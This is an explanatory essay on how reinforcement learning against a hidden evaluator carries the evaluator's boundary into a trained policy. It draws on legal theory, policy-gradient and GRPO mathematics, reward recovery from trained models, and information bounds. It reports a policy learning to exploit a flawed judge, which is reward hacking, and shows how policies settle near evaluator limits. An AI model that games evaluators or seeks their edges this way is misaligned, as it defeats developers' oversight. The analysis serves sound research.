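# Why optimizing a policy against an evaluator exposes the evaluator's hidden boundary

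## Why would hiding the exact boundary of a rule restrain anyone?

People who do not know exactly where a prohibition begins often keep some distance from it, so a vague or secret boundary can restrain them. A taxpayer unsure which deductions the tax office will accept, for example, may claim fewer than the law allows. Developers of AI models might hope for the same effect if they hide the exact standard for acceptable behavior from a model. This arguably fails when they also use the standard to train the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many outputs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earned high rewards. Each reward depends on where the boundary lies, so it gives the model some information about the boundary. After enough rewards, the model may behave as if it knew the boundary, even though nobody described it.

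Researchers call the model being trained a *policy*, because mathematically it is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. Given the same question ten times, a policy might write nine careful answers and one careless one. The *evaluator*, or judge, is whatever scores these outputs. It can be a person, a language model with written grading instructions, or a *reward model*, which has learned from human comparisons to predict which outputs people prefer. A *verdict* is the evaluator's score for a single output, or its decision to accept or reject that output. In each round of training, the policy produces outputs, the evaluator gives a verdict on each, and the training software adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded outputs more probable and poorly rewarded ones less so.

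The *boundary* is the line between the outputs the evaluator accepts and those it rejects. It is hidden if nobody tells the subject, whether a person or a policy, where it is, even if the subject could find out another way.

### Rules for the public and rules for officials

Legal scholars have studied what happens when people cannot see how officials will judge them. *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (Dan-Cohen, 1984) distinguishes conduct rules, which guide the public's behavior, from decision rules, which guide officials' decisions about the public. Dan-Cohen traced the distinction to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who contrasted "Let no man steal," an instruction to everybody, with "Let the judge cause whoever is convicted of stealing to be hanged," an instruction to judges.

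Bentham thought that the rule telling judges to punish theft implied the rule telling the public not to steal, since people who know that judges will hang thieves hardly need to be told not to steal. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen went further and treated law as only directions to officials. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart answered that this view erases the difference between a fine and a tax. Both take a person's money, but only the fine marks the breach of a rule meant to guide that person. Dan-Cohen kept both kinds of rule and added that logic does not require them to match. Judges could punish everyone who breaks a conduct rule or let some people off, and lawmakers have to decide between these on the merits.

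To show how much the two kinds of rule can differ, Dan-Cohen proposed a thought experiment called *acoustic separation*, in which the public and officials live in separate soundproof chambers. The public hears only the conduct rules, and officials hear only the decision rules. Lawmakers could then give the public a strict, simple prohibition while telling judges to excuse some of the people who broke it. The leniency wouldn't tempt anyone to break the rule, because the public wouldn't know about it.

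Acoustic separation is imperfect in practice. People hear about the decision rules and may consider them when choosing how to act, which Dan-Cohen called a "conduct side effect". A lenient decision rule can therefore undercut the strict conduct rule it accompanies. Dan-Cohen nevertheless argued that real criminal law approximates acoustic separation by transmitting some of its rules selectively.

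*Behind the Veil of Legal Uncertainty* (Feldman and Lifshitz, 2011) recommends making a decision rule uncertain when people would otherwise arrange their affairs around it. In bankruptcy, for example, a borrower who knew in advance exactly how much relief the law would give might take on more risk. In employment, a company might call a worker an independent contractor only to avoid paying for benefits, but it has less reason to do so if it can't be sure the label will be accepted. Feldman and Lifshitz put such a choice to a representative panel of Israelis, who said that the legal advantages of not counting as an employer would influence them less if those advantages were uncertain. When the study asked about other people's behavior, however, uncertain advantages did make a difference, so there is some reason to doubt what the respondents said about themselves.

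In these terms, the standard an AI evaluator applies is a decision rule, and any instructions developers give the policy are conduct rules. Hiding the evaluator's boundary is an attempt at acoustic separation.

### How an uncertain limit changes the best choice

Actors who care only about their average profit, and so have no fear of risk, may still keep their distance from a hidden line. Calfee and Craswell (1985) derived this result in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper of the US Federal Trade Commission. In their model, an actor chooses how far to go, a quantity x. A larger x brings the actor more benefit and other people more harm. In one example, x is the risk that sparks from a railroad's engines will set fire to neighboring fields. The railroad raises this risk if it runs more trains or spends less on equipment to catch the sparks. B(x) is the railroad's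 benefit and L(x) is the expected harm to the neighbors. The best level for society, x*, is the one at which a small further increase in x adds as much harm as benefit.

Suppose first that a court sets the legal limit at x* and everybody knows it. A railroad pays for all the harm it causes if it exceeds the limit, and nothing otherwise. The railroad will go exactly as far as x*. This is *edge-seeking*: choosing the most profitable option that is still just permitted. It isn't a problem here because x* is the right limit.

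Now suppose that the railroad has to choose before it learns where the limit is. Let F(x) be the chance that the limit turns out to lie below x. That is also the chance that the railroad will have to pay, so its expected payoff is

B(x) − F(x)L(x).

A small step beyond x* now has two effects on what the railroad can expect to pay. It adds some harm, but the railroad pays for this only if the court finds against it, which leaves part of the cost with the neighbors and tempts the railroad to go too far. The step also makes it more likely that the railroad will have to pay for *all* the harm, including the harm it would have caused without the extra step. This second effect is a reason to hold back. Calfee and Craswell showed that the railroad's net gain from a small step at x* is

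[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*),

where the prime marks a rate of change. If the result is positive, the railroad goes beyond x*, which economists call under-compliance. If it is negative, the railroad stops short of x*, which is over-compliance.

Suppose the harm at x* is 100, one more unit of x would add 10 to both the harm and the railroad's benefit, and the limit is as likely to lie below x* as above it. If the extra unit raises the chance of liability by 2 percentage points, the railroad can expect to pay about 5 for the added harm and 2 for the added chance of liability. The total is less than the benefit of 10, so the railroad goes ahead. If the extra unit raises the chance of liability by 10 points, the expected cost rises to about 15, and the railroad holds back.

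The outcome therefore depends on how the possible limits are spread. If they cluster around x*, the actor keeps clear because each step in that region is dangerous, but if they are scattered widely, one more step barely changes the odds and the actor may as well take it. Stevenson (2004), in *Toward a New Theory of Notice and Deterrence*, quotes a later result by the same two economists that ordinary damage rules deter too much if the uncertainty follows a bell curve around the best level and is not too large. Stevenson welcomed this for criminal law, arguing that most activities close to a crime have little value, so society loses little if people avoid them too.

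The penalty for a slight violation also matters, because a hidden limit keeps profit-seekers at a distance only if crossing it slightly costs them a substantial amount. In the railroad case, a company just over the limit owes the full L(x), so its bill jumps from nothing to a large sum. Calfee and Craswell also examined a rule under which the violator pays only for the harm beyond what the limit allowed. Under that rule, a slight violation costs almost nothing, the second term in the formula disappears, and uncertainty can only make the actor go too far.

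### What experiments with people have found

Real people may also dislike uncertainty for its own sake, which would add to the deterrence in this model. Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, tested for such an effect with 44 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In each of 27 rounds, a student could keep 40 shekels, then about $8, or take 30 more and risk "being caught" and fined. The fines ranged from 35 to 70 shekels and the chances of detection from 5 to 60 percent. At the end, the experimenters drew two rounds at random and paid the students real money according to their choices.

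In each comparison, the experimenters kept the average fine and the average chance of detection constant, and varied how precisely the students knew them. For example, the chance of detection could be exactly 30 percent, either 20 or 40 percent with even odds ("risky"), or either 20 or 40 percent with no information about the odds ("uncertain"). The fine varied in the same three ways. Taking the extra money was always the better bet on average. The table shows how often the students took it, out of a possible 132 times for each combination.

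| Chance of detection | Certain fine | Risky fine | Uncertain fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 75 | 53 | 49 |
| Risky | 60 | 44 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 52 | 44 | 31 |

The students took the risk 57 percent of the time when they knew both figures exactly, and 23 percent of the time when they knew the odds of neither. Most of the drop came when even odds replaced a fixed figure, and the further difference between even odds and unknown odds was only marginally significant. The result for detection is more surprising, because even odds of a 20 or a 40 percent chance amount to a 30 percent chance, and anyone who cared only about average winnings would have treated them like a known 30 percent. The students' additional restraint seems to reflect a human distaste for uncertainty that Calfee and Craswell's profit-seekers lack.

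This is good evidence that vague consequences can deter, at least for small sums and in a setting with little moral weight. It is weaker evidence about hidden boundaries, because the students knew exactly which choice exposed them to a fine and didn't have to guess where a violation began.

Some evidence suggests that uncertainty about what a rule prohibits can make people less willing to comply. In *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* (New York University Law Review, 2009), Feldman and Teichman gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States different versions of a hypothetical scenario, all with the same expected sanction. In some versions the law was imprecise about what it prohibited, and in others it was clear but imperfectly enforced. The students were less willing to comply when the law was imprecise. Their answers concerned an imagined case and had no consequences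 for them, and the study did not compare a vague law with a fully certain one. Still, the finding weighs against blurring a rule to deter people, since a clear rule with imperfect enforcement did better.

A likely reason is that a vague rule leaves room for excuses. *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023) reports experiments with 3,226 American online workers who had money at stake. Ambiguity in a rule substantially reduced compliance and softened people's disapproval of others who bent the rule. On this account, many people follow a rule until they get a chance to break it in their own favor, and an unclear rule is one such chance. Social norms may also explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) found that precise rules and vague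 standards had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about the social norm, but different effects when they did.

The closest test of Calfee and Craswell's model is a laboratory experiment by Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*. Participants chose a level of activity subject to a legal threshold, whose position the experimenters made more or less variable. With a little variability, participants stayed below the best level. As the variability grew, they stopped being cautious and eventually exceeded that level. The model predicts roughly this pattern as the possible limits spread out. This suggests that a hidden boundary restrains people best when they already have a fair idea of where it is.

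People also differ in how they respond to uncertainty. *Ambiguity and enforcement*, a theoretical and experimental study of whether police should reveal how they deploy their resources, concludes that secrecy reduces crime if potential offenders dislike uncertainty. If they are drawn to it, the paper recommends disclosure.

### One try at a hidden limit

A numerical example illustrates the cautious case. Suppose a person chooses a pressure level x from 0 to 1 without knowing the limit t. The person earns x if x is at or below t, and loses 0.5 if x is above it. If the true limit is 0.7, anyone who knew this would choose x = 0.7 and earn 0.7.

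Now give the person a single try and no hint about the limit, so that every value of t from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. The chance that a level x is safe is then 1 − x, and the chance that it is too high is x. The expected payoff is

x(1 − x) − 0.5x = 0.5x − x².

The person's expected gain is largest at x = 0.25, where it is 0.0625. A level of 0.5 only breaks even on average. A level of 0.7 is in fact the best choice, but to the person it looks like an expected loss of 0.14. A sensible person therefore stops at 0.25, far inside the limit. This example is a case of Calfee and Craswell's model with B(x) = x, F(x) = x and L(x) = x + 0.5. The loss L(x) is x + 0.5 because a person who crosses the limit forfeits the x that a safe choice would have earned and loses another 0.5.

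This calculation does not use the true limit. The person would choose 0.25 whether the limit were 0.2, 0.3 or 0.9, even though 0.25 would break the rule if the limit were 0.2. The safety margin comes entirely from what the person believes about the limit, and better beliefs shrink it. If a colleague lets slip that the limit is between 0.6 and 0.8, the best single choice becomes 0.6. Most of the margin is gone, although the person still does not know the exact limit and the penalty has not changed.

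The restraint therefore depends on people learning little about where the boundary is. A person with only one try cannot use the result to do better later, or make up the 0.5 lost by a mistake. Little feedback has the same effect even when people make many choices. The students in the Jerusalem experiment made 27 decisions, but they found out only at the end whether they had been caught, and only for the two rounds that counted, so Baker and colleagues expected no significant learning from one round to the next. Outside the laboratory, people and firms who deal with the same officials year after year do learn, and others can pay for that knowledge. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an analysis of how people act when law is uncertain, concludes that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, and that a regulator can counter this by clarifying the law or reminding people that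 it is still unclear.

The restraint also depends on how the person chooses. Someone with one try picks a level that does well on average across all the places the limit might be, most of which are wrong. A reinforcement learning policy does not need a belief about the limit, because its probabilities change in response to verdicts that all come from the limit the evaluator actually applies.

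## How does training carry a hidden rule into a policy?

Reinforcement learning changes a policy through hundreds or thousands of small updates. The evaluator's rule determines the rewards, which determine the direction of each update.

### One update

The methods called *policy gradients* repeat the same few steps. Once the evaluator has given each output in a batch its reward R, the software subtracts a *baseline* b, usually an estimate of what the policy earns on average. The difference, R − b, is the output's *advantage*, which is positive if the output did better than usual. Finally, the software moves the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, in proportion to

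(R − b)∇log π(y).

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to output y, and ∇log π(y) is the direction of change in the weights that raises log π(y) fastest. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, making y more likely, and a negative advantage moves them the other way. Averaged over many outputs, these steps point in the direction that most increases the policy's expected reward. The baseline doesn't change that average direction as long as it doesn't depend on the output, but it makes individual updates much less noisy.

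The rule enters this formula only through R. The term ∇log π(y) depends only on the policy's weights and the output, so it is the same under any rule. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article about fine-tuning models by training a small number of added parameters, notes that, given the training so far, only the advantage depends on the unknown reward function, and the advantage is a single number. Training therefore requires neither the text of the grading instructions nor the evaluator's weights. The evaluator could be a program on a server that the people training the policy can't inspect, or a person who has never put the standard into words.

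In the pressure example, a level x earns x up to a hidden limit t and loses 0.5 above it. Suppose a policy draws x from a normal distribution with mean μ = 0.6 and standard deviation σ = 0.05, and training can change only the mean. Then ∇log π(x) is (x − μ)/σ², which is positive for draws above the mean and negative for draws below it. The table shows four draws under two possible limits.

| Level drawn | ∇log π | Reward if t = 0.70 | Advantage | Reward if t = 0.75 | Advantage |
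|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | −24 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| 0.58 | −8 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| 0.62 | 8 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| 0.74 | 56 | −0.50 | −0.81 | 0.74 | 0.12 |

The baseline here is the average reward of the four draws. The update is the average of each draw's advantage times its ∇log π, scaled by a step size such as 0.001. With a limit of 0.70, the update lowers the mean from 0.600 to 0.587, and with a limit of 0.75, it raises the mean to 0.602. The policy and its outputs are the same in both cases, and the update changes direction because one verdict differs.

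### Grading answers against each other

Many language models now learn through a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to supply the baseline. GRPO does without that network. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the software computes the advantage of answer i as

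Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The advantage therefore depends only on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. GRPO also has a clipping rule that limits how far one round of updates can push an answer's probability, and it often includes a penalty for moving away from the *reference policy*, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO in which programs check the answers. Mellum2's developers preferred these checks to a learned reward model, whose noise could have dominated the training signal.

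With yes-or-no verdicts, the advantages depend only on how many answers in the group the evaluator accepts. For groups of eight, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives the advantage of each accepted answer as √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share of answers the evaluator accepts. If the evaluator accepts one answer and rejects seven, the accepted answer gets about 2.5 and each rejected answer gets about −0.35. If it accepts seven and rejects one, each accepted answer gets about 0.35 and the rejected answer gets about −2.5.

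If the evaluator accepts all eight answers in a group, or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A yes-or-no boundary therefore affects training only through groups with answers on both sides of it. A rare rejection in a mostly accepted group counts heavily against that kind of answer, and a rare acceptance in a mostly rejected group counts heavily in favor of that kind, whether the answer was good or the evaluator made a mistake.

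### The pressure example with many tries

A person with one try and no hint about the limit did best at 0.25. Consider a policy that starts with its mean at that level and receives many verdicts, all based on the same limit of 0.7. Its expected gradient, the average direction in which the mean moves, is

Φ((t − μ)/σ) − (t + 0.5)p(t − μ).

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, so the first term is the share of draws that fall within the limit. A small increase in the mean raises the reward for each of those draws by the same amount. The second term is the reward lost by pushing some draws over the limit. Each draw that crosses loses the 0.7 it would have received and another 0.5, or 1.2 in total. The density of the policy's noise at the limit, p(t − μ), measures how many draws are about to cross.

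When the mean is 0.25 and σ = 0.05, almost no draws come near the limit, so the gradient is 1 and training raises the mean. The gradient is still 0.89 at a mean of 0.55, but at 0.60 it is −0.32, so training pushes the mean back down. The mean settles at about 0.59, where the gradient's two terms balance, without the policy having any estimate of t.

The climb depends on the reward, because a policy that earned the same amount at every permitted level would have no reason to approach the limit. Given a reward that rises with x, the distance that remains depends on how widely the policy's draws scatter:

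| Spread σ | Mean settles near | Distance from the limit | Share of draws over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.696 | 0.004 | 0.02% |

The railroad in Calfee and Craswell's model held back because it was unsure where the limit was. The policy's mean stays away from the limit only because its draws are imprecise. That margin would remain even if somebody wrote the true limit into the training software and set the mean at the best level for the given spread of draws.

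The policy's imprecision may not last either. If training can change σ as well as μ, it will tend to shrink σ, because the policy's average reward is about 0.57 when σ is 0.05 and about 0.67 when σ is 0.01. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds more generally that maximizing expected reward pushes a policy to concentrate on few outcomes, and that a penalty for leaving the reference policy opposes this pressure without removing it.

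The limit affects where the mean settles, but not what a person with one try would choose. With σ = 0.05, and ignoring the few draws outside 0 to 1, the mean would settle near 0.11 for a limit of 0.2, near 0.30 for 0.4 and near 0.79 for 0.9.

Training can also miss the boundary altogether, because the verdicts carry it into the policy only if some of the policy's outputs fall on each side. Suppose the policy starts with its mean at 1.0 and a spread of 0.05. Almost every draw is over the limit and earns the same −0.5, so all the advantages are zero and the mean stays where it is. Thinking Machines notes that a language model that starts out earning no reward at all likewise learns nothing.

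### Reading the reward back from the policy

When training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the best possible policy has a simple formula that can be rearranged to give the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) made this older result widely known and used it to train language models directly on people's comparisons of answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

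The usual penalty is β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the outputs the policy π produces, where π_ref is the reference policy. The number β sets how much the penalty counts. For a given prompt, training tries to maximize

Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where r(y) is the reward for output y and the sums run over all possible outputs. Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), both parts fit under one logarithm:

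−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) would form a probability distribution if they added up to 1. Dividing each by their sum, Z, turns them into one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

With this substitution, the quantity to maximize becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The policy has no influence on the first part. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π* itself. Rearranging its formula gives the reward:

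r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Z depends on the prompt but not on the output, so the reward for an output is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied its probability, plus a constant for each prompt.

The effect of training depends heavily on β. If one output's reward is 1 higher than another's, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(1/β), which is about 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the reference policy produces an output once in a thousand tries, and that output has a reward of 1 while all others have 0, the best policy would produce it 0.7 percent of the time at β = 0.5 and 96 percent of the time at β = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 5 in one of their experiments. The same difference in reward would multiply the odds by almost half a billion at β = 0.05 and by 1.2 at β = 5.

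The formula also applies to the pressure example. If the reference policy picks every level from 0 to 1 with equal probability, 30 percent of its choices exceed the limit of 0.7. For the best policy, that share is 6.7 percent at β = 0.5 and about 0.002 percent at β = 0.1. The logarithm of π*/π_ref rises linearly with x and drops suddenly at 0.7. Levels just above the limit are 11 times less likely than levels just below it at β = 0.5, and about 160,000 times less likely at β = 0.1. Anyone who could compute both policies' probabilities could find the limit from this drop without seeing a verdict.

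### Where the formula stops working

Some information about the rewards is missing even in theory. Because of the constant, rewards that differ only by a fixed amount for each prompt lead to the same best policy. An evaluator that rejects every answer to a question would leave the policy unchanged on that question, and so would one that accepts every answer. The scale is also missing. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* that comparing the models from before and after training gives only the ratio between the size of the rewards and β, not either value separately. Neither gap would hide the drop at 0.7, since adding a constant or changing the scale would not move it.

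A greater difficulty is that the formula describes the best policy, and real training may stop well short of it. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) lists several reasons: optimization is imperfect, models have limited capacity, and some developers use no KL penalty. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that clipping has a similar effect to a penalty and so keeps the formula roughly valid. However, its proof assumes every probability stays within a narrow band around the reference policy. In GRPO, clipping compares the policy with a recent version of itself, so small permitted changes can add up to a large departure from the reference policy.

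The formula can also change an output's probability only if the reference policy gives that output a probability above zero, since zero times any factor is zero. Language models typically give every string of text a probability above zero, so in theory they meet this condition. In a finite training run, however, the evaluator never judges outputs that are too rare for the policy to produce, so the finished policy may not reflect how the evaluator would have judged them.

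Reading a reward step by step has two further complications. Oh and colleagues show that when a model's work includes unpredictable events, such as a user's reply or the result of a web search, the ratio of probabilities gives each action's advantage rather than its exact reward. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) examines reward models built from such ratios and trained on verdicts about whole answers. That training constrains only an answer's total score, so the scores for individual steps can be unreliable.

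### Recovering rewards from trained language models

Despite these limits, researchers have recovered much of the reward from real models using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that would explain a model's behavior.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then fitted a new reward function to explain each trained model's behavior and tested it on 500 labeled sentences. It classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger one. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. The researchers already knew that the hidden reward concerned toxicity and sorted their examples by it, so the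 study is weak evidence that an outsider could discover an unknown rule.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) recovers a reward using only samples from a model before and after training. For each prompt, the researchers trained a network to score one answer from the trained model above four from the original. The unknown Z cancels in this comparison. They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, trained in turn on five known reward models. The recovered reward agreed with the true one on 84 to 88 percent of answer pairs. When they trained fresh models on the recovered rewards, a language model judge preferred the new models' answers 46 to 49 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if both sets of answers were equally good.

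This is strong evidence that a trained policy contains most of what its reward model favored. It's weaker evidence about the exact position of a boundary, because the recovered reward disagreed with the true one on about one pair in seven, and errors seem most likely on close calls.

The change that training makes in one model can serve as a reward for another. Feng and colleagues took a small model that other researchers had trained with automatically checked answers, and computed how much that training had raised or lowered the probability of each word. They then rewarded a larger model for following these shifts, without using a checker. The larger model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 56.7 to 63.1 percent, although the small model scored only 51.3. Training the larger model to directly imitate the small one lowered its score to about 50. The difference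 between the two versions of the small model had apparently preserved the useful part of the checker's verdicts.

Different rewards can produce much the same policy, which limits how much of a reward can be recovered from the policy. Joselowitz and colleagues obtained eight reward functions that classified sentences about equally well but gave them quite different scores. Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 copies of one model on different rewards, such as formality, readability and variety of vocabulary. The resulting changes in the models' probabilities varied along only about half as many independent directions as the rewards did, so some differences between the rewards had little effect on the policies.

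### Three meanings of "exposed"

When people call an evaluator's rule exposed, they may mean any of three things, each of which can be true without the others: the policy's behavior has moved to the boundary, somebody could recover the rule by studying the policy, or the model itself could generate a description of the rule.

Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on math problems with GRPO, using a judge's verdicts as the only reward. To check their setup, they built one judge that accepted any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. By step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers, the policy was exploiting the flaw. The model did not have to know that the flaw existed or be able to describe it.

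Behavior can also reach a boundary without making the rule recoverable. In the pressure example with σ = 0.05, the mean settles at about 0.59 when the limit is 0.70 and the loss for crossing it is 0.5. It also settles at about 0.59 when the limit is 0.73 and the loss is 5, because the harsher penalty keeps the policy slightly farther from the limit. Someone who saw only the final mean and did not know the penalty could not tell these rules apart.

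A policy that follows the rule may not be able to state it. Training directly improves its descriptions of the rule only if the rewarded outputs include such descriptions. A language model might still work out the rule and explain it correctly, or it might give a plausible but wrong explanation.

The argument against relying on a hidden boundary depends only on how training changes the policy's behavior. Developers who hide a boundary hope to keep the policy well inside it, but in the example, the policy is already close to the boundary once its mean has settled at 0.67. This happens even though the policy consists of just two numbers, a mean and a spread, and has no way to describe the boundary.

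## How much of a rule can the verdicts carry?

A limit on one scale is about the simplest rule an evaluator could have. Real standards are usually more complicated, and each verdict gives only a little evidence about them. Counting the possible verdicts gives an upper bound on how much of a rule a policy can learn from training.

### Counting verdicts

Information theory measures evidence in *bits*. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and it halves the remaining possibilities. Two accept-or-reject verdicts can come out in four ways, three in eight, and n in 2ⁿ. A learner with no other evidence must reach the same conclusion from the same verdicts on the same outputs, so n verdicts can distinguish at most 2ⁿ rules.

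Seven verdicts can distinguish 128 rules, which is enough to locate a limit between 0 and 1 to within 1 percent. Binary search does this by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range and discarding the half that the verdict rules out. If the limit is 0.7, the first four tests are at 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875. After seven tests, the limit must lie between 0.695 and 0.703.

In the pressure example, three of the seven tries exceed the limit and lose 0.5 each. The searcher earns 1.01 in total, while someone who chose the cautious level of 0.25 every time would earn 1.75. But the searcher can now earn 0.695 on each try, and is ahead after two more. Anyone who expects to face the same hidden limit many times therefore has a good reason to explore.

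A learner that can't choose its test cases needs many more verdicts. To keep its share of misjudged cases to at most ε, a learner needs a number of verdicts proportional to log(1/ε) if it chooses the cases, or to 1/ε if the cases are random, according to *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023). In the pressure example, it takes about 200 random levels to shrink the gap between the highest accepted level and the lowest rejected one to about 0.01.

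Mistakes by the evaluator also raise the number of verdicts needed. If one verdict in ten is wrong at random, each carries at most 0.53 bits, and even the best search needs about 13 verdicts instead of seven. Finer scores can lower the number, since a grade from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3 bits.

### Most verdicts carry less than one bit

A yes-or-no verdict carries a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. If the chance of acceptance is q, the average information is the verdict's *entropy*:

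H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

| Chance of acceptance | Average information per verdict |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.01 bits |

At 99 percent acceptance, a rejection is worth 6.6 bits when it comes, but it seldom comes, and each acceptance is worth about 0.01.

A learner gets more information from a verdict when it is less able to predict that verdict from the output. If half of a policy's answers are plainly good and half are plainly bad, the evaluator accepts 50 percent of them, but the learner could have predicted every verdict and so learns nothing about where the evaluator draws the line. Similarly, someone who knows that a pressure of 0.5 is allowed learns nothing from an acceptance at 0.3. Verdicts near the boundary are the most informative because they are the hardest to predict.

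GRPO doesn't use all of this information, because a group of answers that all receive the same verdict has no effect. If the evaluator accepts 99 percent of answers, all eight verdicts are the same in 92 percent of groups of eight.

The policy in the pressure example is also far less efficient than binary search. With a spread of 0.05, four draws per update and a step size of 0.001, its mean takes roughly 500 updates, or about 2,000 verdicts, to climb from 0.25 to 0.59. On average, only three or four of those verdicts would be rejections. For most of the climb, the policy learns only that more pressure brings more reward, which is information about the task. It gets evidence about the limit near the end. The policy still reaches 0.59, and 2,000 verdicts are few by the standards of language model training.

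### The ceiling for a whole training run

Thinking Machines derived a limit on what a policy gradient can learn from one *episode*, meaning one complete attempt and its reward. Let R be the unknown reward function, A the advantage, S the direction ∇log π, and G the resulting update, which is S times A. Write I(G; R) for the number of bits that G provides about R, given the training so far. Then

I(G; R) ≤ I(S, A; R) = I(A; R | S) ≤ H(A).

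The first step holds because multiplying S by A can't create new information. The second holds because S is the same under any rule, so S alone contains no information about R. The remaining information comes from the advantage and can't exceed the advantage's entropy. If the advantage can take only two values, the limit is one bit, however large the model is.

At one bit per episode, a run with about 10,000 math problems and 32 attempts at each can supply at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. Those 5.3 million episodes could supply at most one bit each.

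These figures are upper bounds. Thinking Machines points out that how much a policy learns depends on where it starts, among other things. Most of the information must also be about the task. When a policy is rewarded for correct answers to math problems, the verdicts mainly favor ways of reasoning that lead to correct answers. They reveal a quirk of the checker, such as a wrong answer it accepts, only when an attempt happens to trigger it.

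A small share of the total could still be enough to describe a boundary. As plain text, 320,000 bits is 40,000 characters, while a page of grading instructions has perhaps 3,000. The ceiling is therefore too high to protect a standard much if it fits in a few pages.

Experiments with very small updates suggest that useful changes in behavior need very little information. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math word problems while allowing only 13 adjustable numbers, totaling 208 bits, to change. The model's accuracy rose from 76 to 91 percent, and with 120 adjustable numbers it reached 95 percent. The policy received about 90,000 verdicts (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, three passes through the set), and an update of at most 208 bits held most of what they achieved.

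The model could improve so much with so few bits because it already had most of the necessary skill. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models like this one may have seen similar problems before, and Llama models needed larger updates. The same reasoning applies to learning a boundary. If a model can already write both cautious and reckless answers, training only has to change how often it writes each.

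Bridgewater's *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports a similar result for a 4-billion-parameter model in four areas, including programming and general knowledge. The researchers trained a large version by reinforcement learning, trained a very small update to imitate it, and compressed that update to a few kilobytes with only a mild loss of accuracy. The small size let them prove that the gains would carry over to new questions of the same kind. A file that small cannot store separate verdicts on roughly half a million training questions, so it must mostly contain general patterns.

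### Is reinforcement learning starved of information?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that reinforcement learning supplies too little information to teach a model much. A language model first learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Each token supplies up to 16 bits of information early in that training and perhaps 3 bits later on. In reinforcement learning, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single bit, and on long tasks it may write over a million. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than next-token prediction.

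The shortage is worst when the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose it has to guess one word out of 100,000. The right word would give it 16.6 bits, but a verdict on a random guess gives it only about 0.0002 bits on average, because the verdict is almost certain to be "wrong". A policy that starts far from acceptable behavior can therefore receive many verdicts and learn almost nothing from them.

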